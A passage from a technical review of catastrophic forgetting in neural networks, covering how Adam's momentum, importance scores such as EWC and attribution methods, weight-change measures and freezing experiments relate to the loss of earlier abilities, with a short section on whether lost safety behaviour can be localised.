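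They had more success with a narrower aim, which was to put an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin would fall almost to zero. They took the smallest margin the fact reached in one reference run and subtracted a safety distance of 0.01 to get the available room, $a$. They then subtracted $R$, the largest shift in the margin that changes in the measured responses during the run could cause. The more the remaining room, $a - R$, exceeds the expected size of the random effects of different batch orders, the lower the limit on the probability of forgetting.

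If $a$ is 0.7 and $R$ is 0.2, for example, 0.5 remains for random effects. If $R$ is 0.8 instead, nothing remains and the method gives no guarantee. The condition for a guarantee is therefore $R < a$, which means the responses must change by less than the fact's distance from the boundary.

Su and Zhang tested the limits in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. The full calculation certified 23.8% of the eligible facts as having a forgetting probability below 5%, and none of them was lost in any test run. A simpler calculation that ignored $R$ certified 81.0%, but forgetting significantly exceeded its limits in 14 of the 112 cases. The simpler calculation failed on 34 facts, all of which had $R \ge a$.

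The condition is stricter than necessary, since most facts with $R \ge a$ also survived. The guarantee applies to the linear model, so the evidence that the condition works on real networks is experimental. Su and Zhang also noticed the pattern only after seeing some of the data. The full calculation then held in 43 further cases planned in advance, but these included only three facts on which the simpler calculation failed. All the tests used plain stochastic gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps. Under Adam, the measured responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

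Su and Zhang's condition applies to facts, so it does not identify the parameters that will cause forgetting. However, the failed forecasts are a reason to distrust a ranking of parameters based on gradient products measured only at the start of a run.

### Conflict by layer and the removal of an attention head

Conflict can also be divided among layers. In their study of text that Pythia models had memorised, Eichin and colleagues separated the effect of an update on a passage into three factors: the size of the passage's gradient, the size of the update and the alignment between their directions. Let $\Phi$ be the passage's gradient, averaged along the update, and $u$ the vector that the update subtracts from the parameters. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, which is a sum over layers $r$:

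$$\cos(\Phi, u) = \sum_r \frac{\Phi_r \cdot u_r}{\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|} .$$

The update lowers the loss on the passage if the value is positive and raises it if the value is negative. The layers' values can be added and compared because they share one denominator.

In the one-billion-parameter model, eventually memorised passages that occurred often in the training data had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with updates on themselves, compared with about 0.25 for rare memorised passages and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. For the frequent memorised passages, alignment with updates on other text turned negative at about step 256 and kept falling, which fits the forgetting described earlier.

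The frequent passages were also strongly aligned with each other, at first mainly in the lower attention layers. Eichin and colleagues suspected a shared mechanism and looked for it among the attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. In the three attention layers with the greatest alignment, they set the parameters of one head at a time to zero.

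With one head in the first layer removed, the one-billion-parameter model could recite only 6 of the 64 memorised passages in the sample. Loss on text the model had not memorised rose by about 0.25, so the head also mattered for other predictions. The first layer supplies information to every later one, so removing a head there could stop the model from retrieving memories stored elsewhere.

The same search found no comparable head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. In these models, the alignment between passages moved to higher layers. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be more refined and exist in several copies. Removing one head at a time would not reveal such copies if the remaining heads could still perform the same function.

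## Old and current gradients in the optimiser's step

Multiplying old-task and new-task gradients shows the effect of a plain gradient step on old-task loss. But with Adam, most of each step comes from gradients computed at earlier updates, so a step can raise old-task loss even when a plain step using the current new-task gradient would lower it.

Let $m_{t-1}$ be Adam's running average of past gradients before update $t$, $b_t$ the current new-task gradient, and $P_t$ the factor by which Adam scales each parameter's movement. At the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the movement is the sum of a stored part $h_t$ and a current part $c_t$:

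$$\delta_t = \underbrace{-0.9\,P_t\,m_{t-1}}_{h_t} \; \underbrace{-\,0.1\,P_t\,b_t}_{c_t} .$$

In the updated average, gradients from one to four updates ago have a combined weight of 31%, those from five to sixteen updates ago 42%, and older ones 17%. The current gradient and the six before it have just over half of the total weight under the formula in *Nested Learning* (2025). Before scaling, the stored part is nine times as long as the current part if the gradients are identical, and about twice as long if they are unrelated vectors of equal size.

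Suppose that for one parameter the stored average is 0.2, the current new-task gradient is −0.5 and the old-task gradient is −1. A plain gradient step would increase the parameter and lower old-task loss. Adam's new average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13, so Adam decreases the parameter. With a scaling factor of 0.01, the stored gradients add 0.0018 to old-task loss and the current gradient subtracts 0.0005.

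### Confusion and leakage

Ruscio and colleagues measured these opposing effects in language models. They also divided old-task loss in two, because a model can fail an old question either by choosing the wrong one of the old answers or by producing some other token. If $S_A$ is the set of old answers and $y$ the correct one, then

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x,\, Y \in S_A)}_{\text{confusion}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log p(S_A \mid x)}_{\text{leakage}} .$$

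Confusion depends only on the relative probabilities of the old answers, and leakage only on their total probability. Suppose the old answers are "good" and "bad", and "good" is correct:

| | Before new task | After new task |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "good" | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "bad" | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Probability of all other tokens | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Confusion (nats) | 0.357 | 0.223 |
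| Leakage (nats) | 0.105 | 1.386 |
| Old-task loss (nats) | 0.462 | 1.609 |

The model now gives "good" four times the probability of "bad", up from 2.3 times, so confusion has fallen. But if the word "sports" has a probability of 0.5, the model will output "sports". *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) uses a similar factorisation for class-incremental learning, multiplying the probability of the right task by the probability of the right class within it.

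### What the models forgot

The experiments used Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Each model trained for 600 updates on sentiment and then for 128 on news topics, with a single token as the answer. Adam's running averages carried over from the first task to the second. Each model was run with three random seeds and two sets of topic answers, one that reused the sentiment tokens and one that had its own, for a total of 18 runs.

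Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In two SmolLM2 runs, confusion fell by more than leakage rose, so old-task loss improved even though the model gave fewer correct answers. Leakage was higher with separate answer tokens in all nine pairs of runs, although the instructions for the new task also differed between the two conditions.

With separate tokens, all three Pythia runs ended with zero accuracy over the full vocabulary. When Ruscio and colleagues compared only the two sentiment answers, the correct one was more probable for 63%, 78% and 81% of the texts.

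These figures don't show that the models could still classify sentiment as well as before. Guessing between the two old answers would give about 50% accuracy, and the same three runs had started at 84% to 88%. Accuracy between the two old answers fell in 11 of the 12 Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, although confusion fell in ten.

Overconfidence could explain this mismatch. In one Pythia run, confusion fell by 0.83 nats, so it was at least that high before the new task. A model that always gave the two answers equal probability would have a confusion of 0.69 nats. This model's confusion was higher even though it chose correctly 84% of the time, so it must have been very confident in some of its mistakes. Training on the new task may have reduced that confidence without making the model better at telling positive texts from negative ones.

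### The effects of the stored and current parts

To trace leakage to the two parts of the step, Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs and computed the gradient of leakage, $g_\ell$, at every update on 32 test texts. Multiplying it by each part of the movement and adding up the results gives

$$\Delta L_\ell = \sum_t g_{\ell,t}\cdot h_t + \sum_t g_{\ell,t}\cdot c_t + E .$$

The remainder $E$ consists mainly of the error from using only the gradient at the start of each step. In all 13 runs, the stored part added to leakage and the current part reduced it. Four of the runs gave these results, in nats:

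| Run | Stored part | Current part | Remainder | Actual rise in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, seed 61, separate tokens | +11.183 | −2.709 | +2.062 | +10.536 |
| Pythia, seed 51, separate tokens | +4.591 | −0.675 | +0.624 | +4.540 |
| SmolLM2, seed 52, separate tokens | +1.859 | −0.195 | +0.214 | +1.878 |
| Pythia, seed 52, shared tokens | +0.667 | −1.131 | +0.599 | +0.136 |

In the Pythia run with shared tokens, the two parts sum to −0.464, which predicts a fall in leakage, but leakage rose. The sum also had the wrong sign in one other Pythia run, where it was −0.049 and leakage rose by 0.084. The remainder was positive in all 13 runs, as expected if leakage mostly curves upwards along the steps. The signs of the two parts are therefore more reliable than their exact shares of the rise.

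The effect on confusion was less consistent. The stored part increased confusion in the three replayed Pythia runs and reduced it in the four SmolLM2 runs.

### The age of the harmful gradients

The stored part can be divided further, because the running average is a weighted sum of all earlier gradients. In the Pythia run with seed 51 and separate tokens, the 4.591 nats came from these sources:

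| Source of the stored gradients | Contribution to leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| New task, 1–4 updates old | −0.649 |
| New task, 5–16 updates old | +3.382 |
| New task, 17 or more updates old | +1.841 |
| Old task | +0.017 |

Both groups of older new-task gradients added to leakage in all 13 runs, and the most recent group reduced it in 12. Gradients left over from the old task had little effect, partly because their weight falls by a tenth at every update. Clearing the average only when the task changes would therefore leave most of the harmful gradients in place. When Luo and colleagues cleared Adam's averages before fine-tuning, their model still soon stopped using the deleted grammar rules. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that optimisers cleared at every task change were still less stable than its proposed method.

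Each new-task gradient is the current gradient at one update and part of the stored average at later ones, so the same gradient could reduce leakage at first and add to it later. Ruscio and colleagues found that the stored part's effect on old-task loss varied mainly because its direction changed relative to the old-task gradient, which barely turned from one update to the next. But the totals by age don't track individual gradients, and the researchers caution that these totals do not establish age itself as the cause.

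In *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) added a second, much slower gradient average to Adam and found that gradients could remain useful for tens of thousands of steps. Their optimiser also slowed forgetting during training. Old gradients may have helped here because a long average in ordinary training preserves information about earlier data, whereas the harmful gradients in Ruscio and colleagues' runs came from the new task.

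Momentum also made the damage persist from one update to the next. In Pythia trained with Adam, a recent rise in old-task loss predicted another large rise at the next update with a ranking score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without momentum (the running average of gradients), the score was 0.42, slightly worse than chance.

### Resetting the stored gradients

To test whether the stored gradients affect forgetting, Ruscio and colleagues set the average of those gradients to zero partway through new-task training. They kept the model, the batch and Adam's average of squared gradients the same. The reset changes the length of the next step, so they rescaled the step within each block of parameters to the length it would have had without the reset.

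The immediate effect of a reset on old-task loss varied with the seed. At update 8 of one SmolLM2 run, the ordinary step raised the loss by 0.080 nats, while the step after a reset lowered it by 0.036. With another seed, the ordinary step lowered the loss by 0.038 nats and the step after a reset lowered it by 0.012.

The longer-term results were more consistent. The researchers reset the average at update 8, 32 or 64 and continued training for 32 updates. Averaged over these three starting points, the reset lowered final old-task loss in all six Adam runs, by a mean of 0.127 nats in Pythia and 0.267 in SmolLM2. In Pythia, it lowered leakage by 0.227 nats and raised confusion by 0.100. Accuracy over the full vocabulary was 6.3 percentage points higher with the reset, but accuracy between the two old answers was almost the same.

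Some of this benefit may come from slower learning of the new task. When the researchers compared Pythia models at the same new-task loss, the reset lowered old-task loss by only 0.026 nats at a new-task loss of 1.0 and raised it by 0.004 nats at 0.75. The experiment shows that the stored gradients affect retention, but not that a reset gives a much better trade-off between retaining the old task and learning the new one.

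Removing the average altogether did not prevent forgetting either. Ruscio and colleagues trained Pythia on both tasks with $\beta_1 = 0$, so that each step used only the current gradient, at the same learning rate as ordinary Adam:

| Seed | Rise in old-task loss, ordinary Adam (nats) | Rise with $\beta_1 = 0$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 22 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| 23 | 1.36 | 1.46 |

For two of the three seeds, the model forgot more when the optimiser did not use stored gradients. However, the models already differed at the start of the new task, because each had learned the old task with its own optimiser. A large contribution from stored gradients therefore does not mean that removing them would eliminate forgetting.

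Comparisons between optimisers also suggest that momentum is only one factor. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent often forgot less than those trained with Adam, which adds both momentum and a separate scaling of each parameter's step. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compared AdamW with methods based on Muon, an optimiser that also uses momentum but makes its update about equally strong in every direction of a weight matrix. At the same loss on the new data, the Muon-based methods caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small language model and 2.1 times as much in another.

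### Changes within a single step

Ruscio and colleagues also checked how well the gradient at the start of a step predicts the step's full effect. They integrated the old-task gradient along individual steps, using the path-integral principle described earlier, and multiplied the result separately by the stored and current parts of each step.

Of 96 updates sampled evenly from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, 87 passed the numerical checks for total old-task loss. Nineteen of those 87 raised old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. The starting gradient accounted for most of the rise in 17 cases, and curvature substantially increased it in the other two. In a larger set of sampled and selected updates, all the updates that failed the numerical checks came from Pythia, so the frequency of strong curvature effects there is uncertain.

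This result is compatible with the large remainders over whole runs. In the Pythia run where the sum had the wrong sign, the remainder of 0.599 nats averages less than 0.005 nats per update over 128 updates. Errors of that size hardly matter for one large rise, but they add up over the run.

The starting gradient's predictions are occasionally badly wrong. In a separate experiment, eight models learned to assign one of two colours to each of 32 invented objects and then learned new assignments. At one update of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the starting gradient predicted that old-task loss would fall by 0.130 nats, but it rose by 0.288. The gradient also predicted that the stored part of the step would lower the loss by 0.089, but over the full step that part raised it by 0.310. Such reversals occurred in four of the 421 updates with large rises.

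### Sources, places and larger models

This method separates the forgetting caused by stored gradients from that caused by current gradients, but it doesn't show which parameters are responsible. A total of +4.591 nats from stored gradients could come mostly from the output embeddings, mostly from the lower layers, or from small effects throughout the network.

The calculation could also show where in the network forgetting arises, because each product of a gradient and a movement is a sum over parameters. For parameter $i$, the stored part contributes $g_{\ell,i}\,h_i$ and the current part $g_{\ell,i}\,c_i$. Yang and colleagues already do this for each parameter's full Adam movement, but they don't separate stored from current gradients. The delay from momentum may well matter more in some layers than in others. Lan and colleagues found that it mattered more in the last layer of an image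 classifier, although they did not measure forgetting.

The main experiments used only small models, one order of tasks, single-token answers and 128 new-task updates. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for much larger models or longer answers. Su and Zhang studied models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they trained on the new task with plain gradient descent, so the steps had no stored part.

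Evidence on how model size relates to total forgetting is also mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship across most abilities, while *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported more forgetting in larger models.

Training settings may matter as much as size. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.0 percentage point but left its average score on earlier abilities 9.3 points higher. With a lower learning rate, the model also changes less between the step that computes a gradient and the later steps that apply what remains of it, so old gradients might do less harm. Testing this would require separating the stored and current parts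 of the optimiser's step at several learning rates in the same model.

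## Importance scores and distance moved as proxies

Calculating how much a parameter contributed to forgetting requires old-task gradients throughout new-task training, so many studies use substitutes that take less computation. Before the new training starts, some studies estimate how important each parameter is to the old task. Others wait until training ends and measure how far each parameter moved during it. Neither quantity measures how much forgetting the parameter caused.

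### Importance, distance and damage

Suppose three parameters are at the minimum of the old task's loss and don't interact. By the second-order formula above, a parameter with curvature $h$ that moves a distance $\Delta$ raises the loss by $\frac12 h\Delta^2$.

| Parameter | Curvature | Distance moved | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 3 | 0.045 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

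Parameter A is by far the most important to the old task, but it did not move and caused none of the forgetting. B moved six times as far as C but caused almost no forgetting. C caused 92% of the forgetting, although it ranks first in neither importance nor distance moved.

An importance score depends only on the old task, so it can't be used to predict which parameters the new task will move. The distance a parameter moves measures that change but contains no information about the old task.

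### Elastic Weight Consolidation

The best-known importance score comes from Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. EWC adds a penalty to the new-task loss $L_B$ for moving parameters away from their old values $\theta^*_i$:

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2, \qquad F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

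The average is over old-task inputs $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the network's own predictions. A parameter scores highly if a small change in it strongly alters those predictions. Synaptic Intelligence uses the same kind of penalty but computes its scores from the path the parameters take during training.

$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian of the old-task loss if the network's predicted probabilities match the data. In that case, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is the second-order estimate of forgetting without the interactions between parameters. EWC omits these interactions because the full matrix for a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries.

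The two-weight product network shows the effect of this omission. At (1, 1) both weights have a score of 1, so the penalty is 0.01 whether both rise by 0.1 or one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. But the first change raises the true loss about 440 times as much as the second.

The error can grow with the number of parameters. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 weights and the loss is half the squared change in that output. Raising every weight by 0.001 changes the output by 1 and the loss by 0.5, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.0005. *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension* (Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre, 2025) notes that the Fisher matrix is rarely diagonal in practice and cites a method that rotates the parameter space to make the matrix closer to diagonal.

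Fisher scores also describe the network only near its old parameters. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and increasing one parameter by 1 raises the log-odds of that answer by 1. The parameter's Fisher score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If new-task training lowers the log-odds by 6, the probability falls to 0.20 and the loss rises by 1.61 nats, nine times the penalty of 0.18. A parameter can have a low score because the network is confident, even though moving it far would do serious damage.

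### Scores based on attribution

Newer methods score a parameter by how much it contributes to the network's output. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) use Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. This method starts with the score of the predicted next token and works backwards through the network, dividing that score among the terms of each sum in proportion to their size.

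Suppose a unit receives inputs of 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and 3. Its output is 1 + 3 = 4, and its share of the token's score is also 4. The method assigns 1 and 3 of that share to the two products, then splits each amount equally between the weight and its input, so the weights score 0.5 and 1.5.

Liu and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each task and calculate these scores on examples the copy answers correctly. They rescale the scores and combine them across examples. When the model later learns the tasks in sequence, they multiply each parameter's gradient by $1 - \bar R_i$, where $\bar R_i$ is the parameter's highest score on any earlier task, with negative scores set to zero. A parameter whose highest score is 0.8 keeps a fifth of its gradient.

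This gate slows changes to important parameters under plain gradient descent. It has almost no effect under Adam, because a constant factor on the gradient cancels when Adam divides by recent gradient size. To protect a parameter under Adam, the gate would have to shrink the update after this division.

The experiments used ten tasks from Concept-1K, a set of questions about concepts, and seven from TRACE, which range from summarising meetings to completing code. Average scores after the last task were:

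| Method | Llama 3B, Concept-1K | GPT-2, Concept-1K | Llama 3B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.75 | 5.87 | 36.45 |
| EWC | 13.33 | 0.10 | 22.68 |
| Bottom layers frozen | 13.37 | 6.17 | 33.05 |
| Replay | 13.58 | 7.57 | 33.36 |
| Attribution scores | 16.35 | 7.92 | 41.99 |

Attribution scores gave the best average in every column. With GPT-2, they came first on five of the ten tasks and tied on a sixth, although the paper's text claims nine.

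These averages mix forgetting with failure to learn. Scores on the last task isolate failure to learn, since no later training could have overwritten that task. With GPT-2, EWC scored 0.24 on the last task, compared with 10.58 for ordinary training, so the penalty had mostly stopped the model from learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of the Fisher information. A smaller $\lambda$ might also have helped.

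The same check suggests that some of the attribution method's benefit on Concept-1K probably didn't come from reduced forgetting, because it beat ordinary training by 1.7 points on Llama's last task and by 2.6 on average. The TRACE results fit reduced forgetting better. The method scored 57.66 on the first task, compared with 43.15 for ordinary training, and the two were almost equal on the last.

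Liu and colleagues also found that the most important parameters for summarisation and code completion overlapped little in two separately trained models but much more in one model trained on both tasks in turn. They infer that learning the second task probably changes parameters that are important for the first. But each weight's score includes the weight itself as a factor, so a large weight tends to score highly on both tasks when they share a network, and some of the extra overlap could therefore arise without interference.

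### Low scorers in the MLP layers

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) trains only unimportant parameters, rather than slowing the training of important ones. It works on the down-projection, the last matrix in each MLP layer, where each row produces one coordinate of the layer's output.

To score a row, they scale its output from zero up to its actual value in seven steps and average the gradient of the model's answer score along the way. This adapts Integrated Gradients but omits the final multiplication by the output's value, so the result is an average slope. They calculate the scores on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects, then train the lowest-scoring rows, taking the same number from every layer, and freeze everything else.

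The method preserved earlier abilities well. After Llama 3.1 8B learned to call software tools, its scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 1.23% with 30% of the rows trained, compared with 16.11% with LoRA. Accuracy on the new task was about the same, at 58.93% and 58.32% respectively.

Two further tests examined the scores themselves. Setting the top-scoring 1% of rows to zero lowered the benchmark scores by 36.73%, while removing the lowest-scoring 1% lowered them by 11.35%. The scores therefore carry real information about which rows the model uses, although deleting a row is a much larger change than training it. The other test trained 10% of the rows in a small Qwen model, chosen in three ways:

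| Rows trained | Average fall on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores, equal number per layer | 8.86% |
| Lowest scores in the whole model | 30.48% |
| Highest scores in the whole model | 39.04% |

Choosing low-scoring rows instead of high-scoring ones reduced the fall by 8.6 percentage points, and spreading the low-scoring rows evenly over the layers reduced it by another 21.6. High-scoring and low-scoring rows cluster in the same layers, so selecting either kind across the whole model concentrates training in those layers. Much of LoKI's benefit may come from avoiding that concentration, and random rows spread evenly over the layers might do nearly as well.

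Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a random control. In the *Model-Dowser* comparison described earlier, selecting parameters by importance score worked better than selecting them at random. Sun and colleagues found that updating the parameters with the highest gradient scores caused more forgetting than updating random ones, which supports the same conclusion if we treat those scores as measures of importance to general abilities. Protecting high-scoring parameters can therefore work better than protecting random ones, but in *Model-Dowser* most of the improvement came from updating fewer parameters.

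### Locating forgetting by how much each part changes

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?*, looked for the parts of image classifiers that change most between tasks. For each group of parameters, they calculated the average absolute difference between its values at the same epoch of two consecutive tasks:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{|\theta_\ell|}\,\big\|\theta_\ell^{\,t+1} - \theta_\ell^{\,t}\big\|_1 ,$$

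where $|\theta_\ell|$ is the number of parameters in the group.

In class-incremental learning, the last layer changed more than the other trained layers. Among the convolutional layers, those nearest the input changed most. When the type of image changed but the classes stayed the same, the last layer changed no more than the first convolutional layer.

In networks with batch normalisation, the stored means and variances changed the most. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, and stores running averages of both for use at test time. These averages are updated from the most recent data, not by gradient steps, so they would shift on a new task even if every weight stayed fixed.

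Ranking groups by $C_\ell$ also compares quantities in different units, since activation variances and convolutional weights have no common scale. Even among weights, the scale is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes how far each layer has to move to produce a given effect.

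Zhao and colleagues went beyond measuring change. After training, they retrained only the most changed groups for 300 steps on a few hundred stored examples from all tasks. These groups held 1.13% of the parameters in a small dense network, 0.32% in VGG-11 and 0.15% in ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, the repair had these effects on ResNet-18:

| Method used during training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
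|---|---|---|
| A-GEM (adjusts gradients using stored examples) | 19.47% | 57.84% |
| Replay | 57.64% | 65.47% |
| DER++ (replay that also matches earlier outputs) | 67.06% | 69.08% |

Training on all the classes together gave 81.05%. The A-GEM result is the most striking because, before the repair, that network did no better than one trained with no protection against forgetting. The unrepaired 99.85% of its parameters must still have produced activations that helped separate the old classes.

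A successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired parts caused the forgetting. Retraining the last layer on old examples is much like training a linear probe, and it can compensate for damage in the layers below. A small repair may also work better when there are few stored examples, since retraining more parameters risks overfitting.

There is some evidence of damage elsewhere from a variant in which Zhao and colleagues trained a network without replay and paused periodically to repair it. On a set of medical images, the best result required also retraining a block of convolutional layers that held 18.91% of the parameters. Retraining the final convolutional block, which had changed least and held 75% of the parameters, made the result worse.

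For large language models, the evidence from weight changes is poor. Imanov (2026), *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, is too unreliable to show where forgetting occurs. It reports the largest weight changes in the MLP down-projections, but its first version named attention as the main source of early forgetting. The first version also contradicts itself, reporting the most forgetting between dissimilar tasks and then a correlation in which forgetting increased with task similarity. The paper reports fine-tuning closed commercial models without explaining how.

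### Large movements without forgetting

The mismatch between distance moved and damage also appears in a network's activations. Zhang and colleagues trained a French language model to label people, places and organisations in transcribed speech. They compared it with a model trained from the start to label four more types, including phone numbers and email addresses, and with one that learned those types later. For each class, they measured how far the average activation vector lay from its position in the original model. They scored accuracy by F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true names found.

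| Class and training | Distance from original | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, all types from the start | 3.52 | +1.7 |
| People, new types afterwards | 2.96 | −8.2 |
| Places, new types afterwards | 2.82 | −20.9 |
| Places, all types from the start | 2.16 | −0.9 |

The largest displacement came with a small improvement. The worst loss came with a change in the shape of the cluster of activations. For places, this change was more than four times as large when the model learned the new types afterwards as when it learned everything together. A class can remain easy to recognise if all its activations shift together and the layer that takes them as input adapts.

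The number of parameters that move is no better a guide to forgetting. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) compared training all parameters with freezing most of them. They proved that, in a linear model, freezing causes less forgetting than training all parameters when the tasks' ideal parameters are close enough together. In eight experiments on image classifiers, freezing changed forgetting by between −3.9 and +0.8 percentage points, and more than 20 points remained in every case. Forgetting increased only on bird photographs that they had corrupted to make the tasks less alike, which fits the theory.

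In one LoKI comparison, forgetting fell as more parameters moved. When the share of trained rows in the small Qwen model rose from 10% to 30%, the average drop in benchmark scores shrank from 8.86% to 0.46%. The run with more trained rows used a 60% lower learning rate, which probably explains the improvement.

### What a correlation can establish

A layer's movement can correlate strongly with forgetting without causing it. Suppose only one of two layers affects the old task, but both move further the longer training lasts. Across runs of different lengths, forgetting will correlate with the movement of both layers. Differences in learning rate or in how much the tasks differ can produce the same false association.

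Such correlations may still be useful for prediction. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, searched for a quantity that would predict forgetting across supervised training and reinforcement learning. The size of the weight changes didn't consistently do so. The shift in the model's outputs on the new task did better. They measured it by the KL divergence, which for one input is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y p_{\text{before}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y)}{p_{\text{after}}(y)} .$$

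A quadratic curve based on this shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. The relationship was weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would account for 27% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the relationship by deliberately varying the output shift. They trained a small classifier to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so they could teach the task with many different sets of labels. Training on the labels that required the smallest output shift caused the least forgetting of clothing, even less than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but the output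 shift is measured for the whole network and doesn't identify the parameters responsible.

The equivalent test for individual parameters is to change how far one group of them moves and measure the effect on forgetting. The simplest version is to freeze the group. Without an intervention, we can draw a firm conclusion only about parameters that never moved, whose contribution is exactly zero.

### Whether lost safety behaviour has a location

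The same distinctions matter for chat models that become less safe after further training on harmless data. The decline in safety might come from changes to the parameters most important for refusing harmful requests, in which case freezing those parameters would prevent it.

Research on deliberately removing safety behaviour gives reason to doubt that importance scores identify the parameters responsible for forgetting. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified a sparse set of regions critical to safety, but freezing them protected the model only against minor changes. The paper suggests that further training may create new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the parameters that store a behaviour can differ from those whose changes disable it.

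Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in directions that combine many weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they compared the directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the weights most with random directions. Changes along these directions affected behaviour more than changes along random ones, for both useful and harmful learning. Removing these directions from an update that mixed the two reduced harmfulness no more selectively than removing random ones, and removed more of the useful learning.

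These results are evidence against the existence of a separate set of safety directions that could be protected without hindering other learning. They don't show which individual weights matter when the new data are entirely harmless. To find out, researchers could track each parameter's contribution to the loss on refusals during harmless training, compare the totals with importance scores calculated beforehand, then freeze the highest-scoring parameters in one run and an equal number of random parameters in another.

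## Freezing parts of the network during training

In a freezing experiment, researchers train two copies of a network on the same new task. They train one copy as usual and, in the other, hold one group of parameters at its old values while the rest train. If the second copy forgets less, some of the forgetting in the first copy depended on changes to that group.

The network still uses the frozen parameters in every calculation, and gradients still pass through them to earlier layers. Freezing only stops the optimiser from updating them, including through momentum and weight decay.

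Jonghyun Han, Younghoon Song and Jongyoul Park used this design in *A Deafening Silence*. They define a group's causal share as the fraction of forgetting that disappears when they freeze it. Let $F$ be the rise in old-task loss during training and $G$ the fall in new-task loss. Then

$$\text{causal share} = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{frozen}}}{F_{\text{ordinary}}}, \qquad \text{change in learning} = \frac{G_{\text{frozen}}}{G_{\text{ordinary}}} - 1 .$$

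Suppose ordinary training raises old-task loss by 0.5 nats and lowers new-task loss by 2.0 nats. With one group of parameters frozen, old-task loss rises by 0.3 nats and new-task loss falls by 1.9 nats. Freezing the group prevents 40% of the forgetting, which is the group's causal share, and reduces new-task learning by 5%.

A freezing experiment should measure how much it reduces new learning as well as forgetting, because freezing the whole network would prevent both entirely. It also needs a control that freezes an equal number of parameters elsewhere in the network, since freezing even a random set can reduce forgetting.

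### Early experiments on translation and image models

In *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) divided translation networks into five components and trained them further on patents. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In the German and Russian systems, freezing any one component lowered the score by at most 0.9 points compared with training everything. Training only the German encoder, which held 7% of the parameters, raised the score by 20.1 points, 3.8 fewer than training everything.

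One component could evidently perform much of another's function. The German encoder also moved more than five times as far when it trained alone, although the researchers chose the learning rate separately for each run, which may explain some of the difference. They did not measure forgetting.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) trained transformers mainly on news and then on legal, biomedical or spoken text. In each run they either froze one part of the network or trained only that part. Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting the most and did not lower quality on the new text. Freezing any other single part made little difference. Training only the MLP layers gave good results on the new text. Training only the embeddings caused less forgetting, but the network learned little.

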